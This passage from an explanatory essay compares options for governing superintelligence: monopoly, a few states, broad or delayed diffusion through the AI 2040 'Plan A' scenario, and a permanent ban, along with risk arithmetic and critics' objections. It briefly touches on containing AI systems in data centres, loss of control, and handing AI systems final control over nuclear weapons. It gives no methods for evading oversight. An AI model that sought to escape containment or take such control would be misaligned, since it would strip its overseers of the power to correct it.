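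Stopping diffusion at the right moment may be hard. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a company that publishes a powerful model's weights with safeguards against retraining. Researchers break the safeguards within months, and criminals use the model to attack businesses and local governments. The major powers then ban the publication of large models, but nobody can recall the ones already released. The scenario is fictional, but a real ban could easily come too late for the same reason.

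### A handful of states

A small group might avoid the worst of both extremes. Herd thinks it would be safer for several reasonably cooperative people to control one superintelligence jointly than for one person to control it alone, because averaging their wishes would dilute the influence of anyone with horrible values. This works only if the system obeys the group as a whole and no member can profit by seizing control from the others.

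If rivals have separate systems, Herd expects a leader to sabotage everyone else's projects. He finds only one lasting rivalry fairly plausible, in which the United States and China advance in parallel because nuclear weapons deter each from sabotaging the other. Hendrycks and colleagues' plan instead relies on the threat of sabotage to stop either side from pulling ahead. If nuclear weapons did prevent sabotage, neither side could use it to stop the other, and the balance would last only as long as neither found a much faster method. Herd also thinks accidents or betrayals will happen eventually, especially if people spread into space.

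The best argument for limiting superintelligence to a few states is that they would need to keep the peace for only a few decades, until they had a better arrangement. During that time, everyone else would depend on their goodwill.

### A permanent ban

The LessWrong post that called deploying AGI an act of aggression objected to the power it would give its owners. A commenter on a 2026 post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, developed this into an argument against every plan except a halt. The commenter argued that for any plan that manages the risks of AI while spreading power widely, there is a similar plan that differs only in leaving the power with whoever carries it out, and that governments and companies with the technology would always prefer the second plan. They might, for instance, agree to inspect each other's data centres but drop the rule that protects users' private conversations.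 A halt avoids this problem because nobody gets the technology.

A ban would also keep rulers dependent on other people. Its inspectors, police and soldiers would be humans who could refuse orders, unlike a monopolist's machines.

The main objection to a permanent ban is that enforcing it would itself concentrate power. Chip controls weaken as training gets cheaper, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, argues that stopping this trend completely could take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a slowdown of the whole economy. Some supporters of a ban accept such measures. One commenter on Kokotajlo's plan wanted governments to dissolve the AI laboratories and outlaw training AI researchers or investing in their work. Even if officials from rival countries shared the enforcement, these rules would restrict what universities teach and what scientists may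 tell one another.

A permanent ban would also have to survive every future government. The nuclear agreement with Iran took effect in January 2016, and the United States left it in May 2018. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. If a ban had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 50% chance of collapsing within 23 years. Alexander adds that during a delay people remain exposed to dangers that AI might help with, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He concludes that a delay should last for decades, not centuries.

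Many people who want a halt want it to be temporary. One participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's plan wanted a delay of at least 25 years, and another hoped that people could use the time to raise human intelligence before deciding. AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, replied that a halt "might even be better" than its own proposal. Support for a permanent ban specifically on grounds of power is thin and comes mainly from forum posts and comments. The case for a ban is strongest before the technology becomes cheap and hard to police.

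### One gamble or a risk every year

Sole control seems to carry a one-time risk of a bad ruler, while under the hazard formula diffusion carries a risk of catastrophe every year. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Risk of catastrophe | Total after 10 years | Total after 100 years | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off risk of 10%, then safety | 10% | 10% | 10% |
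| 1% every year | 9.6% | 63% | Near certainty |
| 0.1% every year | 1% | 9.5% | Near certainty |
| 1% in the first year, halving every five years | 5.6% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| One-off risk of 10%, then 0.1% every year | 11% | 19% | Near certainty |

A constant yearly hazard of 1% adds up to a 10% risk in about 10.5 years, and one of 0.1% does so in about 105 years. Any constant hazard eventually adds up to more than a one-off risk of 10%, so diffusion can be safer in the long run only if its hazard falls. A hazard that started at 1% would have to halve at least every seven years to keep the total below 10% forever. This might happen if defenses improved faster than weapons, as they do in the later stages of Garfinkel and Dafoe's models.

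If ten governments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a catastrophe in any year, the cumulative chance of one would reach 10% in about 10.5 years. With two governments, it would take about 53 years.

The last row describes monopoly more fairly, because the ruler's position would remain dangerous after he had secured it. He could die without an agreed successor or lose his mind, and somebody close to him could steal control of the system. A flaw in the only superintelligence would also affect everyone at once, with no independent system to detect it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state which won the AI race might not be able to stay stable internally. Herd expects the danger to fall as the ruler grows wiser, while cousin_it expects it to rise as flattery cuts him off from reality.

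The totals also count all catastrophes as equally bad. A plague that killed a third of humanity would leave survivors who could rebuild, but a tyranny that no one could overthrow might last as long as its machines did. Someone who thinks the tyranny is worse should accept a higher total risk from diffusion.

### Waiting until the danger has passed

People who would delay diffusing superintelligence hope to start once the yearly hazard is already low. In early 2023 Sam Altman sent a draft of OpenAI's plans for AGI to Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. The draft said that the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance should all be "widely and fairly shared", and OpenAI later published that sentence unchanged. Soares wholeheartedly agreed about the benefits. But he expected that early AGIs could give their holders a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and he compared equal access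 to them with putting a nuclear bomb in every household. He thought it would be critical for everyone to have similar access once the world had got through the period of acute danger.

Soares also thought it was a bad idea to make the early decisions about preventing the world's destruction by committee. He opposed a small group taking direct control of the world, and preferred a system that acted on what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. But he warned that nobody should try to build such a system under time pressure, so somebody would still have to hold the early systems for a while. In his comments, he didn't explain how that group would give up its position, or who would decide that the danger had passed.

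### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026, is a detailed attempt to solve this problem. It describes the course Kokotajlo's group thinks governments should take, called Plan A. In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, a member of the team, on the aim of spreading the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

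The two governments don't have to trust each other, because they can inspect each other's chips. They send auditors to the few factories that make advanced AI chips, trace the chips already sold, and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario but isn't listed as an author, reports an estimate that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The group calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which gives the plan one of its deadlines. Both countries raise a limit on AI capability at the same speed. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems as good as the best human experts, and millions or billions of copies work on alignment inside data centres designed to contain them.

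Plan A spreads power mainly by slowing the leader. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that other companies and countries would catch up if the leading laboratories had to publish their research and nobody's progress accelerated. In the earlier model of catching up, this reduces the leader's growth rate *g* and increases the speed of diffusion *d*. Each country continues to regulate its own companies. Governments pay citizens a dividend tied to the amount of computing power. In the United States, the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036.

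The plan bans advanced open-weight models, so the public can use these systems but not possess them. Users could switch between many companies in several countries, but they would have no copies of their own to fall back on if all those governments cut off access together.

Kokotajlo also wants the arrangement to be reversible. If the deal collapsed after years of chip production, the race would resume with far more computing power than before. The scenario therefore puts American data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and Chinese ones in Canada, where the United States could. The chips also need regular permission messages from the rival country to keep working. If one side cheats, the other destroys the cheater's data centres and expects to lose its own in return. Hendrycks and colleagues would also have states threaten each other's data centres, but in Kokotajlo's scenario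 both sides agree in advance to make them vulnerable.

Under the plan, this reversibility ends around 2040, when governments give AI systems final control over nuclear weapons and similar powers. Presidents would still make everyday policy, but the system controlling the missiles would refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Forethought considered a similar surrender of power as a way to protect allies and called it "insane" from one point of view. Governments would hand over control only once they were very certain that the systems were aligned, so the pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved.

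Kokotajlo's group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. This figure isn't comparable to Herd's 1–10%, which covers only the risk from the character of a ruler who already has an obedient system, while Kokotajlo's also covers the danger of building one.

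### Would the deal hold?

The most worrying criticism of Plan A is that it could make a later race much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that the world's computing power in the scenario grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Kokotajlo's group estimates that each tenfold increase would make an uncontrolled acceleration about five times faster. An acceleration that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Diffusion would increase the danger, because more companies and countries would have the chips and knowledge to start such an acceleration.

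The plan relies on the threat to destroy data centres. Unlike a nuclear state retaliating against an attack, the victim of cheating has to strike first, knowing it will lose its own data centres in return. By then the cheater may have copied its improved systems to a safe place. Forethought thinks the victim would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent rapid rebuilding, which would mean wrecking most of the physical economy. A president under pressure from companies and voters might hesitate for days, which could be too long.

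Forethought suggests banning new chips and data centres while letting software improve slowly, which would make a broken deal less dangerous. But software progress leaks to secret projects more easily. It may also be harder to make safe, because developers with plenty of computing power can use large models whose reasoning people can read. Forethought leans towards starting with software but is unsure which approach is safer, and it remains sympathetic to the plan overall.

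*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the lack of any procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and the two presidents threaten and yell at each other until they reach a bargain. The post asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo replied that this would still be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. The post's writer pointed out that radar can show unmistakably that missiles are in the air, while evidence of a dangerous acceleration in AI might amount to experts arguing with one another.

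Getting both countries to sign would also be hard. China might expect to catch up without a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Washington would find the deal unacceptable because it gives Chinese firms access to American methods and time to catch up. Forethought fears that if the deal then broke down, China would be in a much stronger position to win the race than it is today.

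Seb Krier, who hopes that AI advocates will bargain for ordinary people, objected that Plan A gives governments tools for repression, such as devices that monitor data centres and the ability to shut down most training. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the American government can already inspect data centres or take over a company, and that the plan would let the public and other countries see what the government sees. This answer is good for published research but weaker for private conversations. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan allows about a million times as much computing power to run without full privacy as with it.

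If people do most of their work and planning through AI on specialised chips, a government that monitors those chips won't need to look at anyone's laptop. This weakens Alexander's reassurance about surveillance in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which is that the plan mainly regulates specialised chips, such as one that costs $40,000, and not phones or laptops.

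Kokotajlo said the plan would still work with much more private use and without the ban on open weights. When a commenter predicted that lifting the ban would lead terrorists to engineer pandemics, a member of the team agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped that defenses built in the early 2030s would prevent the worst outcomes. So even diffusing later would mean accepting either some surveillance of users or some of the danger that the delay was meant to avoid.

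### The options compared

| Option | Who defends it | Main danger | Facts that would make it the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | Herd, if a slowdown is impossible | A cruel or deluded ruler whom nobody can remove | Secure power makes most people kinder, and some cheap weapon has no defense |
| A few states | Hendrycks and colleagues, for a transitional period; Felix, for the United States and China | War between them, or an agreement to rule everyone else | Rivals can detect and stop a breakaway, and can keep dangerous systems from spreading |
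| Broad diffusion as soon as possible | cousin_it, over rule by a few; Zuckerberg; Buterin, if defenses come first | An attack that nobody can stop, or a leader who pulls away | Defenses keep improving faster than weapons, and followers stay close to the leader |
| Diffusion after a delay | Kokotajlo's group; Soares, once the acute danger has passed | The deal breaks down into a faster race, or temporary controllers stay in charge | The United States and China can verify a slowdown, and a decade or so is enough to solve alignment |
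| Permanent prohibition | The LessWrong post on AGI as aggression; some commenters on Plan A; Browne, because of loss of control | A secret project, or a police state that enforces the ban | Any holder would abuse superintelligence, and building it always requires large, visible facilities |
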